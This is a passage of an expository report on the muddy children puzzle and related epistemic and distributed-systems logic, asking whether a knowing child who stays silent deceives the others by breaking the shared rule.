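# Silence in the muddy children puzzle: can failing to act be deception?

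## What is the muddy children puzzle?

The muddy children puzzle is a logic puzzle about a group of children who each don't know whether their own forehead is muddy and work it out by watching what the others do. Logicians and computer scientists use it to study how knowledge spreads through a group. The children learn mostly from moments when nobody moves. The puzzle therefore raises a question in the philosophy of lying. If everyone takes a child's staying put as a sign that she does not know, can a child who does know deceive the others by staying put?

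In the story, n children come in from playing outside, and m of them have mud on their foreheads. Each child sees the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy. He then says, "If you know whether you are muddy, step forward." If nobody does, he keeps repeating the request. Each request and the children's response to it make up one round. The puzzle is to work out who steps forward, and in which round.

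This wording follows *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle* (van Ditmarsch, 2026). Every child is to step forward only at the first request when they know whether they are muddy. If m children are muddy, they all step forward in round m, and the clean children follow in round m+1.

### The assumptions

The proof depends on assumptions that the story barely mentions. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) spell out most of them in *Introduction and Overview*, the first chapter of their textbook *Reasoning about Knowledge*.

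- Each child can see every forehead except her own.
- The father tells the truth, and every child hears him.
- The children reason perfectly: whatever follows from a child's information, she works out in time for the next request.
- The children are truthful. Where the father asks for a step and not for an answer, this means that they follow the rule.
- They respond at the same moment, so no child can wait to see what another does, and afterwards everyone sees who moved.
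- They exchange no other information about the mud.
- All of this is common knowledge. Every child knows it, every child knows that every child knows it, and so on without end.

The last assumption is the most demanding. Suppose only Anne and Bill are muddy. If Anne is unsure whether Bill is truthful, she can conclude nothing from his first response, even if he was truthful. If Cath is muddy too, Anne's reasoning fails even when she only considers it possible that Bill considers it possible that Cath did not hear the father. This is so even if Cath did hear him and Bill knows that she did. In general, as Fagin and colleagues point out, the reasoning for m muddy children requires these assumptions to remain true with "everyone knows that" placed before them m−1 times.

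### The solution

If only Anne is muddy, she sees two clean foreheads. The father has said that somebody is muddy, so she knows it must be her and steps forward in round 1. Bill and Cath each see one muddy forehead and cannot yet tell whether their own is muddy too. But Anne could have known in round 1 only if she saw no mud, so they both conclude that they are clean and step forward in round 2.

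Now suppose Anne and Bill are muddy. Anne sees mud only on Bill. She reasons that if she is clean, Bill sees no mud and will step forward at the first request. When he doesn't, she concludes that she is muddy and steps forward in round 2. Bill reasons the same way about her and steps forward in the same round. Cath, who sees two muddy foreheads, has to wait for round 3.

If all three are muddy, Anne sees mud on Bill and Cath. If she were clean, those two would be in the situation just described and would step forward in round 2. Nobody does, so Anne concludes that she is muddy. Bill and Cath reason the same way, and all three step forward in round 3.

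The general proof is by induction on m, with a single muddy child as the base case. Assume that m muddy children always step forward in round m, and suppose there are m+1 of them. Each muddy child sees m muddy foreheads, so she knows that the total is m if she is clean and m+1 if she is muddy. If it were m, the m children she sees would step forward in round m. They do not, because each of them is also unsure whether the total is m or m+1. After round m, every muddy child therefore knows that the total is m+1, and they all step forward in round m+1. A clean child sees m+1 muddy foreheads and does not know whether the total is m+1 or m+2. When the muddy children step forward, she learns that it is m+1 and that she is clean, so she steps forward in round m+2.

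Many tellings make a narrower request. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, reprint the philosopher Jon Barwise's 1981 text, in which the father asks whether any of the children can prove that they have mud on their heads. In *Towards Syntactic Epistemic Logic* (2022), he asks any child who knows *that* she is muddy to raise her hand. Under such a request, only the muddy children ever respond, and the clean ones stay still even when they know they are clean. The wording makes no difference up to round m, since no clean child can work out that she is clean before the muddy children act. After that it matters for the question of deception, because a clean child who knows that she is clean and does not respond has broken the "whether" rule but kept the "that" rule. The rest of this report uses the "whether" rule, except where a particular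 version of the story has its own.

### Possible worlds

Logicians use possible worlds to keep track of what Anne thinks Bill thinks, which soon becomes hard to follow in English. *A Model for Knowledge*, the second chapter of the same textbook, works through the puzzle this way. Each world specifies which children are muddy and is written as three digits, for Anne, Bill and Cath in that order, with 1 for muddy and 0 for clean. A child knows something if it is true in every world the child considers possible.

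With three children, there are eight possible worlds. Before the father speaks, each child considers two of them possible, the actual world and the one that differs from it only in their own digit. In world 101, where Anne and Cath are muddy, Anne cannot rule out 001, Bill cannot rule out 111, and Cath cannot rule out 100. Joining every pair of worlds that some child cannot tell apart gives a cube with a world at each corner. For n children, it gives an n-dimensional cube with 2ⁿ corners.

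The father's remark removes the corner 000. The rest of the story then runs as follows.

| World (Anne, Bill, Cath) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | impossible once the father has spoken | | |
| 100 | Anne steps forward | Bill and Cath | |
| 010 | Bill steps forward | Anne and Cath | |
| 001 | Cath steps forward | Anne and Bill | |
| 110 | nobody | Anne and Bill | Cath |
| 101 | nobody | Anne and Cath | Bill |
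| 011 | nobody | Bill and Cath | Anne |
| 111 | nobody | nobody | all three |

If the actual world is 110, Anne cannot tell it apart from 010. In 010, Bill would step forward in round 1, so when he doesn't, she can rule that world out, leaving only 110. A round in which nobody steps forward thus removes worlds from the cube, much as the father's remark did.

This model makes two simplifications. First, a child "knows" whatever follows from her information, so the model cannot represent a child who has the information but fails to draw the conclusion. Second, the three digits record only who is muddy, which is legitimate only because everything else is common knowledge. If it were common knowledge that Anne is blind, then in world 111 she would have to consider even 100 possible. If some child might disobey, the worlds would have to record more than mud, because the children's obedience would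 no longer be common knowledge.

### Why the father has to speak

When two or more children are muddy, every child can already see mud on another child, so the father's remark tells them nothing they did not know. Yet without it, they would never find out whether they were muddy themselves.

The explanation is the difference between mutual knowledge and common knowledge. A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone knows it. It is common knowledge if, in addition, everyone knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows *that*, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes students who have each heard that their instructor will be late, though each may think that she alone has heard. Once one of them mentions it aloud to the rest, it becomes common knowledge.

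Here p means "at least one child is muddy", Ep means "everyone knows p", and E²p means "everyone knows that everyone knows p". Cp means that p is common knowledge, so Ep, E²p, E³p and so on all hold. On the cube, Eʲp holds at a world exactly when p is true at every world within j steps along the edges. p is false only at 000, which is m steps from any world with m muddy children. So before the father speaks, Eᵐ⁻¹p is true at such a world and Eᵐp is false.

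When all three children are muddy (111), Anne considers 011 possible. In 011, Bill would consider 001 possible, and in 001, Cath would consider 000 possible. Anne therefore knows that Bill knows that somebody is muddy, but she does not know that Bill knows that Cath knows that somebody is muddy. The muddy children need this missing level. According to Halpern and Moses, they can work out their state from Eᵐp but not from Eᵐ⁻¹p. The father's remark supplies Eᵐp and every higher level at once.

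If the father makes his request without announcing anything, every child has two candidates left in each of the eight worlds, so nobody can move in round 1. The children can all foresee this, so the quiet round rules nothing out, and they enter round 2 knowing only what they knew in round 1. The same holds for every later round.

It also matters that the father speaks to the whole group. If he had told each child privately that somebody was muddy, he would have repeated what she could already see and changed nothing. Fagin and colleagues describe a variant in which each child has secretly planted microphones on all the others. Every child then knows that every other child has heard the father, but this is still not common knowledge, because nobody knows about anyone else's microphones. By the count above, this would be enough for two muddy children but not for three.

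### Where the puzzle comes from

Nobody knows who invented the muddy children puzzle. The oldest candidate that van Ditmarsch found, which resembles it only loosely, is a footnote in an 1823 edition of Rabelais about a parlour game in which players pinch each other's faces. Two of them have secretly blackened their fingers with burnt cork, and each smeared victim thinks that the company is laughing at the other one. Van Ditmarsch gives Maurice Kraitchik's *Mathematical Recreations* of 1942 as the earliest direct source from the twentieth century: three philosophers wake from a nap with painted faces, all of them laugh, and one suddenly stops. But A. A. Bennett had set a version in the *American Mathematical Monthly* in May 1937, reprinted on the website Futility Closet (2009), about n passengers who come out of a tunnel with soot on their foreheads. Bennett numbers the assumptions, among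 them that each passenger knows that the others see, reason and act as described, though strictly even three passengers need one more level of knowledge than this. Littlewood (1953), in *A Mathematician's Miscellany*, has three laughing ladies in a railway carriage, reports that the puzzle had swept Europe many years before, and extends it to n ladies by induction. Littlewood thought that no book had yet printed this extension, though Bennett's problem had already asked for a proof about n people. George Gamow and Marvin Stern's puzzle book of 1958 has forty unfaithful wives in a larger population, so the number of unfaithful wives is no longer the size of the whole group. Barwise's version with children followed in 1981, and from 1984 Halpern and Moses used it to study networks of computers that must coordinate by exchanging messages.

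### Three forms of the rule

In Kraitchik's and Littlewood's versions, one person has a sudden insight, and nothing explains why the other two, who reason just as well, do not have it at the same moment. Later versions give everyone a rule and fixed times to act, but differ in what the rule requires them to do.

In Barwise's version, as in Fagin and colleagues', the father asks a question and the children all answer aloud together. A child who does not know says "No", and the others reason from her answer.

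When the children answer by stepping forward, a child who does not know whether she is muddy stays where she is and says nothing. The others learn something from this only because the father has made his request and everyone knows the rule for responding to it.

In other versions, the act has a purpose besides informing others. In *Cheating husbands and other stories* (Moses, Dolev and Halpern 1986), Queen Henrietta I gathers the wives of her city and announces that at least one of their husbands is unfaithful, and that each wife knows about every husband except her own. She forbids them to discuss their own husbands' fidelity. Any wife who discovers that her husband is unfaithful must shoot him at midnight that day, and everyone hears every shot. Thirty-nine nights pass in silence, and shots are heard on the fortieth. By the same induction as before, forty husbands were unfaithful. After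 each silent night, the wives have common knowledge of one more unfaithful husband than before, although nobody has told them so. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* has a milder case, in which diners with barbecue sauce on their faces wipe it off when a bell rings so that the cook will serve dessert. What the others learn from these acts is a by-product, since Henrietta wants the husbands punished and the cook wants clean faces.

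The choice of version hardly affects the reasoning, because a round of "No" answers, a round in which nobody steps forward and a night without shots all rule out the same possibilities. It does matter when someone does not show what she knows. A child who answers "No" has then told the others something false, while one who stays in her place has told them nothing in words, and a wife who lets midnight pass may have been thinking only of her husband's life.

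## How can the children learn from nobody stepping forward?

When nobody steps forward, the children see the same mud as before, but they learn that nobody in the group yet knows whether she is muddy. Logicians usually model the silence as if someone had announced this aloud.

### A silent round as an announcement

Public announcement logic is a formal language for describing what a group knows before and after everyone hears something true. An announcement deletes every possible world in which its content is false. *Inferentialist Public Announcement Logic* (Eckhardt and Pym, 2024) sets out the standard version and applies it to the puzzle with three children. It treats the father's remark as one announcement and a round in which nobody steps forward as another. Anne's part of the second announcement is ¬(Ka ∨ K¬a), where a stands for "Anne is muddy" and K for "Anne knows that". This means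 that Anne does not know whether she is muddy. The full announcement also includes the matching clauses for Bill and Cath.

When nobody steps forward, the children can rule out every remaining world in which some child would know her own state. A child would know her state in a world if the children have already ruled out the world that differs from it only in her digit.

- The father's remark has already removed 000, which leaves seven of the eight worlds.
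- In 100, Anne's only alternative was 000, so she would know that she is muddy, and "nobody knows" is false there. The same goes for Bill in 010 and Cath in 001. The first silent round deletes these three worlds and leaves four: 110, 101, 011 and 111.
- In 110, Anne's alternative was 010 and Bill's was 100. Both have now gone, so Anne and Bill would know. In 101 and 011, too, two children would know. The second silent round deletes all three worlds and leaves only 111.

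After r silent rounds, only the worlds with more than r muddy children remain. With ten children, there are 1,024 possible worlds at first and 1,023 after the father speaks. Successive silent rounds reduce the number to 1,013, 968, 848 and so on, until only one world remains after the ninth.

The same announcement deletes different worlds the second time because "nobody knows" can stop being true as soon as the children learn it. In world 110, where only Anne and Bill are muddy, nobody knows their own state in round 1, but once that is public, Anne and Bill know theirs. Logicians call an announcement successful if its content is still true afterwards. By this definition, the silence in the last round before the muddy children step forward is always an unsuccessful announcement.

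The children can learn from a silent round even when they all expected it. If all three are muddy, each child sees two muddy foreheads and knows in advance that nobody will step forward in round 1. The silence rules out 100, 010 and 001, which no child considered possible anyway, but it changes what the children know about one another's knowledge. As far as Anne knew, Bill might have considered 001 possible, where only Cath is muddy and would step forward at once. So Anne did not know that Bill knew the round would be silent. After the round, it is common knowledge that nobody stepped forward.

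The children learn from a silent round only if it was not already common knowledge that the round would be silent, which is why they learn nothing without the father's opening remark.

### An announcement or an observed action?

Nobody in the story announces that nobody knows. The children see that nobody steps forward and use the rule to work out what that means. Van Ditmarsch, Ghosh and colleagues (2013) developed public observation logic for cases like this in *Hidden Protocols*. Each world comes with the sequences of actions that people would expect to see if it were the actual one. When people observe something, they delete the worlds in which they would not have expected it. In one example, an onlooker watches Simon greet someone, knowing that the Dutch often kiss three times while most other Europeans kiss twice. After two kisses, she cannot yet tell whether Simon has Dutch connections,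 but a third shows her that he does.

The earlier table of who steps forward in which round lists such expectations for the muddy children. It pairs world 100 with "Anne, then Bill and Cath", world 110 with "nobody, then Anne and Bill, then Cath", and world 111 with "nobody, nobody, then all three". If nobody steps forward in round 1, that rules out the three worlds where someone would have, so the count again falls from seven to four. If nobody steps forward in round 2, that rules out three more and leaves one.

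With announcements, the modeller first translates "nobody moved" into "nobody knows" and then checks which worlds make that true. With observations, the modeller first works out what the children would do in each world, and after that the stillness needs no translation. This second method has an advantage when some people do not know the rule. *On verifying expectations and observations of intelligent agents* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a sender and a receiver have agreed that a certain message means that a decision has been taken. An attacker who knows nothing of the agreement sees the same message and learns nothing from it. Similarly, a neighbour who looks over the fence without having heard the father sees only three children standing still. The first method cannot represent her position, because an announcement has the same content for everyone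 who hears it.

The greeting example also shows why it can be hard to observe that something has not happened. A French greeting ends after two kisses and a Dutch one continues, so after two kisses the onlooker can eliminate neither world. To conclude that Simon is not Dutch, she would have to observe that no third kiss is coming, and the modeller would have to count "no kiss" as an observation. The father's requests solve this problem for the children because each request gives them an occasion to step forward. Once the first occasion has passed, they have all seen that nobody moved in round 1.

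*A Parallel Dynamic Epistemic Perspective over Muddy Children Puzzle* (Macovei, 2023) uses the same logic, but the observed action is the father's question rather than the children's silence. The first question comes with the remark that somebody is muddy and deletes 000, the world with no muddy children. The second deletes the worlds with one muddy child, and the third those with two. A question is easier to observe than the lack of a step, but the children can learn from the repeated question only because the father repeats it when nobody has stepped forward. If he asked three times whether or not anyone had stepped forward, they would have to learn from watching each other instead.

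### A rule that everyone knows

Under the father's rule, a child who knows must step forward, and a child who does not know must stay where she is. The children can learn from silence because of the first requirement. If the father had merely allowed the children who know to step forward, a child who stayed put might or might not know, and the others could conclude nothing. If those who know had to step forward but some of the others also did so on a guess, staying put would still prove that a child does not know, although stepping forward would no longer prove that she does.

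Under a different rule, people can learn something different from the same silence. Later in their chronicle of the queens, Moses and colleagues describe an impatient queen called Margaret, who lets the wives fire into the air. On the first night, every wife must fire if the number of unfaithful husbands she sees is divisible by three, and a wife who sees none shoots her own husband. If there were shots on the first night, every wife whose number leaves a remainder of two when divided by three must shoot her husband on the second night. If nobody shoots on the second night, the wives who fired on the first night shoot their husbands on the third.

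Suppose forty husbands are unfaithful. Each of their wives sees thirty-nine, fires into the air, and wonders whether the total is thirty-nine or forty. If it were thirty-nine, the betrayed wives would each see thirty-eight, which leaves a remainder of two, and they would shoot on the second night. Nobody shoots that night, so the total is forty. A betrayed wife needs one silent night to find this out under Margaret's rule, compared with thirty-nine under the first Henrietta's.

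### A time by which she would have moved

Henrietta I read her orders aloud in the town square. Her daughter, Henrietta II, sends the same orders by letter. Every wife knows that each letter will arrive eventually, but nobody knows on which day. If only one husband is unfaithful, his wife knows of no other unfaithful husband, so she shoots him on the night after her letter comes. If two or more are unfaithful, Moses and colleagues prove that nobody ever shoots.

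Suppose the two unfaithful husbands are married to Mary and Susan. Mary reasons that if her own husband is faithful, Susan will shoot on the day her letter arrives. If a night passes in silence, Susan may have her letter and be waiting for Mary to shoot, or her letter may still be in the post. Mary can't rule out either explanation, however many nights pass, and Susan is in the same position with regard to Mary. With three unfaithful husbands, each betrayed wife learns nothing when the other two do not shoot, because they would not have shot even if her own husband were faithful. The same argument covers any larger number. It also holds if all the letters happen to arrive on the same morning, because no wife knows that they did.

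In van Ditmarsch's version for children, the father says that he will give each child a private envelope with information about the mud, instead of telling the group that somebody is muddy. He then makes his requests as usual. All three children have their envelopes before the first request, but if Anne and Bill are muddy, nobody ever steps forward, because Anne can never rule out that Bill is still waiting for his envelope. Everyone observes when each request is made, so the children share a clock in the ordinary sense, but Anne does not know that Bill already had the information when the father asked.

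The neighbouring city of Mamaringa, built in a ring, gives further evidence for this. A letter travels once around the houses in an order that everyone knows, but with no time limit. Only the last betrayed wife to receive it shoots her husband. If Susan lives before Mary on the route, Mary knows on the day she gets the letter that Susan has already had it. If Mary's husband were faithful, Susan would have to shoot by midnight that day. When Susan doesn't, Mary concludes that her own husband is unfaithful and shoots him the next night. Susan can't reason the same way, because she doesn't know when Mary got the letter. Silence can therefore be informative without a time limit on delivery, but only to someone who knows by other means that the silent person has had her chance to act.

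A time limit on the post restores some of what the wives could learn from silence before orders came by letter. Henrietta III guarantees delivery within a fixed number of days, b, counting the day of posting as the first, but her city has no calendar and her letters have no date. A wife who sees k unfaithful husbands can now conclude that her own is unfaithful after kb silent nights. If b is 2 and she sees thirty-nine, she waits seventy-eight nights. But shots are now ambiguous. With b still 2, suppose Susan's letter arrives on Monday, and she hears Mary shoot on Tuesday night. Mary may have received her letter on Tuesday, seen no unfaithful husband and shot at once. Or she may have received it on Sunday, seen that Susan's husband was unfaithful, and waited two nights for Susan to act. Susan will never find out which happened, so she will never know whether her husband was unfaithful. Moses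 and colleagues show that no wife remains in doubt if each must wait at least b−1 days between discovering her husband's infidelity and shooting him.

The logic of announcements has the same problem when messages arrive at unknown times. A silent round works by making it known that the others are ignorant. *Axiomatisation for an asynchronous epistemic logic with sending and receiving messages* (2025) points out that in one earlier logic of such messages, one person can never know that another does not know whether something is true, because for all she can tell, the news has just reached him. This is a feature of that particular logic, but it describes the trouble with Henrietta II's letters well.

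Without a clock, the children can still solve the puzzle if they talk. *Asynchronous Muddy Children Puzzle* (Trufaș, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) describes a protocol in which each child sends messages giving her name, a round number and a report of "muddy", "clean" or "don't know". A child who sees no mud reports "muddy" from the start, in round 0. Suppose Anne sees mud only on Bill and receives his message "round 0, don't know". Bill must see mud on somebody, and Cath is clean, so Anne is muddy. Anne can conclude this however late the message arrives. But Bill has to send it, whereas in the original puzzle he only had to stand still.

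Finally, the children have to trust each other to follow the rule. If Bill might disobey, his staying put again has two explanations, as it did when his envelope might not have arrived.

### Messages that nobody sends

Computer scientists use the same kind of inference to reduce the number of messages that programs send. In a distributed system, many running programs, called processes, coordinate by sending messages over a network. *Using Time Instead of Timeout for Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* (Lamport, 1984) describes how one process can send a message to another by doing nothing.

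The two processes fix a time T in advance. If the sender has anything to report, it sends a message when its clock reads T; otherwise it does nothing. The receiver waits until its own clock reads T+δ+ε, where δ is the longest time that a message can take to produce and deliver, and ε is the largest possible difference between the two clocks. If nothing has arrived by then, the receiver treats the silence as a special "null" message. Before then, it can't conclude anything from the silence, since a message may still be on its way. The wives under Henrietta II can never conclude anything from silence, because there is no limit δ on how long their letters take. Under Henrietta III, they have a δ but no common calendar. Lamport remarks that with clocks that tick every nanosecond, one process could send another a billion messages a second this way, almost all of them null.

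The meaning of a null message depends on when the sender would have sent a real one. A process that has to report a value of 0 or 1 can send a message for 0 and stay silent for 1, or the other way round. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (Nataf, Goren and Moses, 2022) says that a process sends a null message "in case φ" if, as long as it is working, it stays silent exactly when φ is true. The paper calls a null message genuine only if the process would have sent a real message in some other circumstances. If a process never sends anything at that time, its silence carries no information. The first round without the father's opening remark fails this test, since no arrangement of mud would lead a child to step forward. The paper also cites an older result by Chandy and Misra that generalises the problem with the letters. In a system with no time limits, a process can learn about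 distant events only through chains of real messages.

In *Silence*, Goren and Moses (2018) ask what happens to this method when processes can crash. In a reliable system, if a process always sends a message at a certain time when φ is false, and no message arrives by the deadline, then φ is true. If φ is "Bill does not know whether he is muddy", this is what Anne infers when Bill does not step forward. A round in which nobody steps forward corresponds to what *Byzantine Consensus in the Common Case* (2019) calls a silent broadcast, here from all the children to all the children.

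A crashed process is silent whether or not φ is true, so the receiver can conclude only that φ is true or the sender has crashed. But suppose at most f processes can crash, and more than f processes would each have sent a message if φ were false. If all of those processes stay silent, φ must be true, because at least one of them is still working.

Goren and Moses's main result, the Silent Choir Theorem, shows that something like this is unavoidable. Suppose process i learns that process j started with the value 1, although no message from j has reached i, either directly or through other processes. Then more than f processes must either have heard from j by the previous round (counting j itself) or crash at some point. If nothing crashes, at least f+1 processes must therefore have been in a position to know j's value. Goren and Moses call this group a silent choir.

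The proof is that if the choir were smaller, process i could not rule out that j started with 0 and crashed immediately, and that every process that might have noticed crashed before it could pass anything on. This takes at most f crashes, so it is possible, and everything would look the same to i, so i could not know that the value was 1. If no process can crash, f is 0 and a choir of one is enough, as it is for the children. The theorem states only a necessary condition. Nataf and colleagues point out that i may fail to learn the value even when there is a choir, because its members' silence may not depend on that value.

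Using silence to convey information can greatly reduce the number of rounds a protocol needs. Say n processes, of which at most f may crash, can complete a database transaction only if all of them vote yes. In Goren and Moses's protocol, each of the others sends its yes vote to process 0 in round 1. In round 2, process 0 confirms to f others that all the votes were yes. In round 3, these f processes and process 0 stay silent unless something has gone wrong, and any process that receives no message goes ahead with the transaction. When all vote yes and nothing crashes, this takes three rounds and n+f−1 messages, the smallest possible number. The best earlier protocol with so few messages took n+2f rounds, which is 104 rounds for a hundred processes and at most two crashes.

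### Had he known, he would have stepped forward

Suppose again that Anne and Bill are muddy. In round 1, Anne sees that Bill doesn't step forward. She relies on the conditional that if Bill had known he was muddy, he would have stepped forward, so she infers that he didn't know. He would have known if she were clean, so she concludes that she is muddy. The rule, the timing of the requests and her trust in Bill justify the conditional.

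What Anne can learn from Bill staying put depends on what he would have done in a situation that did not occur. In 110, Bill does not know in round 1 whether he is muddy, so the rule requires him only to stay put. But Anne also considers 010 possible, and there he would have known at once. If he would have stayed put in 010 too, his staying put in 110 gives her no reason to rule 010 out.

In round 1 of 110, Anne can learn about her forehead from Bill not stepping forward if he follows the rule, but not if he would have stayed where he was whatever he knew. He behaves the same way in either case, so she cannot tell which is true by watching the round.

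## What do the others believe when a child who knows stays put?

In the cases below, the children all trust one another at the start, and a child who means to break the rule gives no sign of it. So when a child knows whether she is muddy but stays put, the others keep reasoning as if everyone were following the rule. Their conclusions depend on how many children are muddy and how many of those stay put.

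### Only Anne is muddy

In world 100, Anne knows that she is muddy as soon as the father has spoken, but she stays put in round 1. Bill, who sees mud on Anne but not on Cath, considers 100 and 110 possible. He expects Anne to step forward if the world is 100, so when she doesn't, he concludes that it is 110 and that he is muddy. Cath reasons the same way about herself and concludes that the world is 101. Van Ditmarsch works out that Bill and Cath both step forward by mistake in round 2.

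Bill expects only Anne to step forward with him, because in 110 Cath would see two muddy foreheads and have to wait for round 3. Cath likewise expects only Anne to join her.

| | Bill | Cath |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds the child considers possible before round 1 | 100, 110 | 100, 101 |
| World the child believes in after round 1 | 110 | 101 |
| Who the child thinks will step forward in round 2 | Anne and Bill | Anne and Cath |
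| Who does step forward in round 2 | Bill and Cath, perhaps Anne | Bill and Cath, perhaps Anne |

Cath's step should make Bill reconsider. If he is muddy, Cath has seen two muddy foreheads and can't yet know whether she is muddy too. He could blame her for stepping forward too early, or he could suspect that Anne knew in round 1 and stayed put. That would explain Cath's step, because she too would have seen a muddy Anne who didn't move and concluded, as he did, that she was muddy herself. It would also mean that Bill is clean.

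Anne's behavior in round 2 can help him choose between worlds 100 and 110. If she steps forward, a round late, then one child has broken the rule in either world. In 100 it was Anne, in round 1, and in 110 it was Cath, in round 2. If Anne stays put again, then in 110 both she and Cath have broken the rule, since Anne should have stepped forward with him and Cath should have waited. In 100, only Anne has broken it.

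*A priori Belief Updates as a Method for Agent Self-Recovery* (Cignarale and Kuznets, 2023) describes a recovery of this kind, but the error in its example comes from habit, not from a silent child. Three children, again called Anne, Bill and Cath, play in the mud every day and have come to assume that at least two of them always get muddy. One day only Anne does. She sees no mud on the others, so she knows at once that the assumption is false. Bill and Cath each see one muddy forehead and conclude that their own must be muddy too. When the father asks, all three step forward. Bill expected Anne to step forward but can't explain why Cath did, so he gives up the assumption, and Cath does the same. Both then work out correctly that only Anne is muddy. But the children no longer trust one another's reasoning, because each now thinks the other two have contradictory beliefs.

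If Anne stays put in round 1 and steps forward in round 2, Bill and Cath are in much the same position. They too believe that at least two children are muddy, and each sees one more child step forward than they can explain. But to recover, they have to stop trusting Anne.

The mistake is just as easy to make in a larger group, and more children make it. Baltag, Coecke and Sadrzadeh, in *Epistemic actions as resources*, prove that if the only muddy child in a group of any size hides what she knows, every clean child wrongly comes to believe that he is muddy. In their version the children answer aloud, so she hides it by saying "I don't know". Under the father's rule, the nine clean children in a group of ten would step forward in round 2, each expecting only one other child to do so.

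Those nine can go back to their places, but the wives in Moses and colleagues' story of the queens of Mamajorca discover their mistake too late. Under Henrietta IV, one of the later queens, some subjects no longer obey orders. If exactly one husband is unfaithful and his wife spares him, every other wife, provided she doesn't suspect this disobedience, shoots her own faithful husband on the second night, and only the unfaithful husband survives. Each of these wives expects to hear one other shot, but hears all the others fire at the same midnight as she does.

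### When only two children are playing

Bill found out that something was wrong because Cath stepped forward. When only Anne and Bill are playing, there is no third child whose move could alert him, so his error can last.

Suppose again that only Anne is muddy and that she stays put in round 1. Bill concludes that they are both muddy, so he expects them both to step forward in round 2. If Anne then does so, everything Bill sees fits his false belief, and even a perfect reasoner in his place would have no reason to reconsider until he saw his own face.

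If Anne stays put in round 2 as well, Bill notices that she has broken the rule, but he can't tell when. They may both be muddy, in which case she should have stepped forward in round 2, or she alone may be muddy, in which case she should have stepped forward in round 1. Either way, he sees a muddy Anne who never moves, so he can no longer work out whether he is muddy. To leave him with a stable false belief, Anne has to stay put in round 1 and step forward in round 2, as she would have if he had been muddy too.

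### Anne and Bill are muddy, and only Anne stays put

In world 110, Anne and Bill both know by round 2 that they are muddy. Bill steps forward and Anne doesn't.

Cath sees two muddy foreheads, so she considers 110 and 111 possible. If she is clean, Anne and Bill should both step forward in round 2. If she is muddy, neither should, because all three would be waiting for round 3. She sees only one of them step forward, which she expected in neither case.

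| Who steps forward in round 2 | Does 110 fit? | Does 111 fit? | What Cath concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anne and Bill | yes | no | she is clean, which is true |
| Bill only | no | no | a contradiction |
| nobody | no | yes | she is muddy, which is false |

So Anne's silence leaves Cath with no world that fits both the rule and what she has seen, rather than with a false belief about the mud.

What happens next depends on how Cath treats information that contradicts her beliefs. Van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, describes three ways a listener may respond to a claim that conflicts with his beliefs. He may accept it and end up with contradictory beliefs, reject it and keep the beliefs he had, or accept it and give up enough of his earlier beliefs to stay consistent.

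If Cath responded in the first way, she would believe everything, including that she is muddy and that she is clean, since in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. She also couldn't follow the father's rule. Cignarale and Kuznets point out that an agent who must do one thing if a statement is true and another if it is false would then have to do both. Cath would have to step forward because she knows and stay put because she doesn't. If she instead refused to believe what round 2 seemed to show, she would still not know whether she was in 110 or 111, as if the round had never happened.

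A more sensible Cath gives up an assumption, but the puzzle doesn't determine which one. She can suppose that Anne knew and failed to step forward, in which case the world is 110 and Cath is clean. Or she can suppose that Bill stepped forward a round early, in which case the world is 111 and she is muddy. Each explanation requires one child to have broken the rule once. Cignarale and Kuznets connect this kind of choice with the Duhem–Quine thesis in the philosophy of science, the thesis that a failed prediction shows that some assumption behind it is false, but not always which one. They therefore don't try to give a fixed procedure for choosing which assumption to give up.

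Cath may get more evidence in round 3. If Cath is muddy and Bill stepped forward early, then Anne saw what Cath saw, two muddy foreheads and only Bill stepping forward, so she is equally confused and has no reason to step forward. If Anne does step forward in round 3, the better explanation is therefore that she was late and Cath is clean. If Anne stays put again, both explanations still fit, so she can keep Cath in doubt for as long as she likes.

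A repair can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Cignarale and Kuznets return to the children who assume that at least two of them always get muddy, but this time all three are clean. Each sees no mud, drops the assumption, and comes to believe that she alone is muddy and that the others still hold it. All three step forward, as each expected, so nothing corrects the mistake. Cath could make a similar mistake by picking the wrong explanation in round 2. Her false belief would have begun with Anne's silence, but it would also have required a wrong guess of her own.

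Anne's silence gives Bill reason for doubt too. He believes he is muddy only because Anne didn't step forward in round 1, and he has now seen that she doesn't always step forward when she should. Perhaps she was the only muddy child and ignored the first request as well. Bill can check this against what Cath did. If Anne alone had been muddy and had stayed put in round 1, Cath would have concluded that she herself was muddy and stepped forward in round 2. She didn't, so as long as Bill trusts Cath, he can go on believing, correctly, that he is muddy.

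### Both Anne and Bill stay put

If Anne and Bill both stay put in round 2, Cath sees exactly what she would see in 111. She wrongly concludes that she is muddy and steps forward in round 3.

Whether Cath finds out about her error depends on Anne and Bill. In 111, all three children would step forward in round 3. If Anne and Bill step forward with her, Cath sees what she expected and her error lasts, as Bill's did when he and Anne were playing alone. If either of them stays put, she knows that something has gone wrong.

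If a fourth child, Dora, is also clean, she and Cath each conclude that three children are muddy, Anne, Bill and herself. Both step forward in round 3, which reveals the mistake to each of them, because each expected the other to wait until round 4. In general, the error can survive the next round only if there is a single clean child and all the muddy ones step forward exactly one round late.

After round 1, Anne and Bill each know that they are both muddy and that the other has worked this out too. If they both stay put in round 2 without having planned it together, each can tell that the other is breaking the rule. Only Cath takes their silence to mean that they don't know whether they are muddy.

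### Why all the muddy children have to stay put

The same reasoning works for any number of muddy children, m. A clean child who trusts the rule comes to believe that she is muddy only if all m muddy children stay put in round m.

By the puzzle's solution, no child knows before round m whether she is muddy. Up to round m−1, as Halpern and Moses observe, a muddy child has the same information as a clean child at the same point in a game with one fewer muddy child. So no child can break the rule by staying put before round m. The silence in those rounds is truthful because it correctly indicates that nobody knows, even if every muddy child already intends to disobey. When forty husbands are unfaithful under Henrietta I, the wives learn nothing false from the first thirty-nine silent nights. On the fortieth night, each betrayed wife must choose for the first time whether to obey her orders or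 spare her husband.

In round m, a clean child sees m muddy foreheads, so the total is m if she is clean and m+1 if she is muddy. All the muddy children she sees would step forward in this round if the total were m, and none would if it were m+1. Let s be the number who actually step forward.

- If s = m, only a total of m fits, and she correctly concludes that she is clean.
- If s = 0, only a total of m+1 fits, and she wrongly concludes that she is muddy.
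- If s is anything in between, neither total fits, and she has a contradiction.

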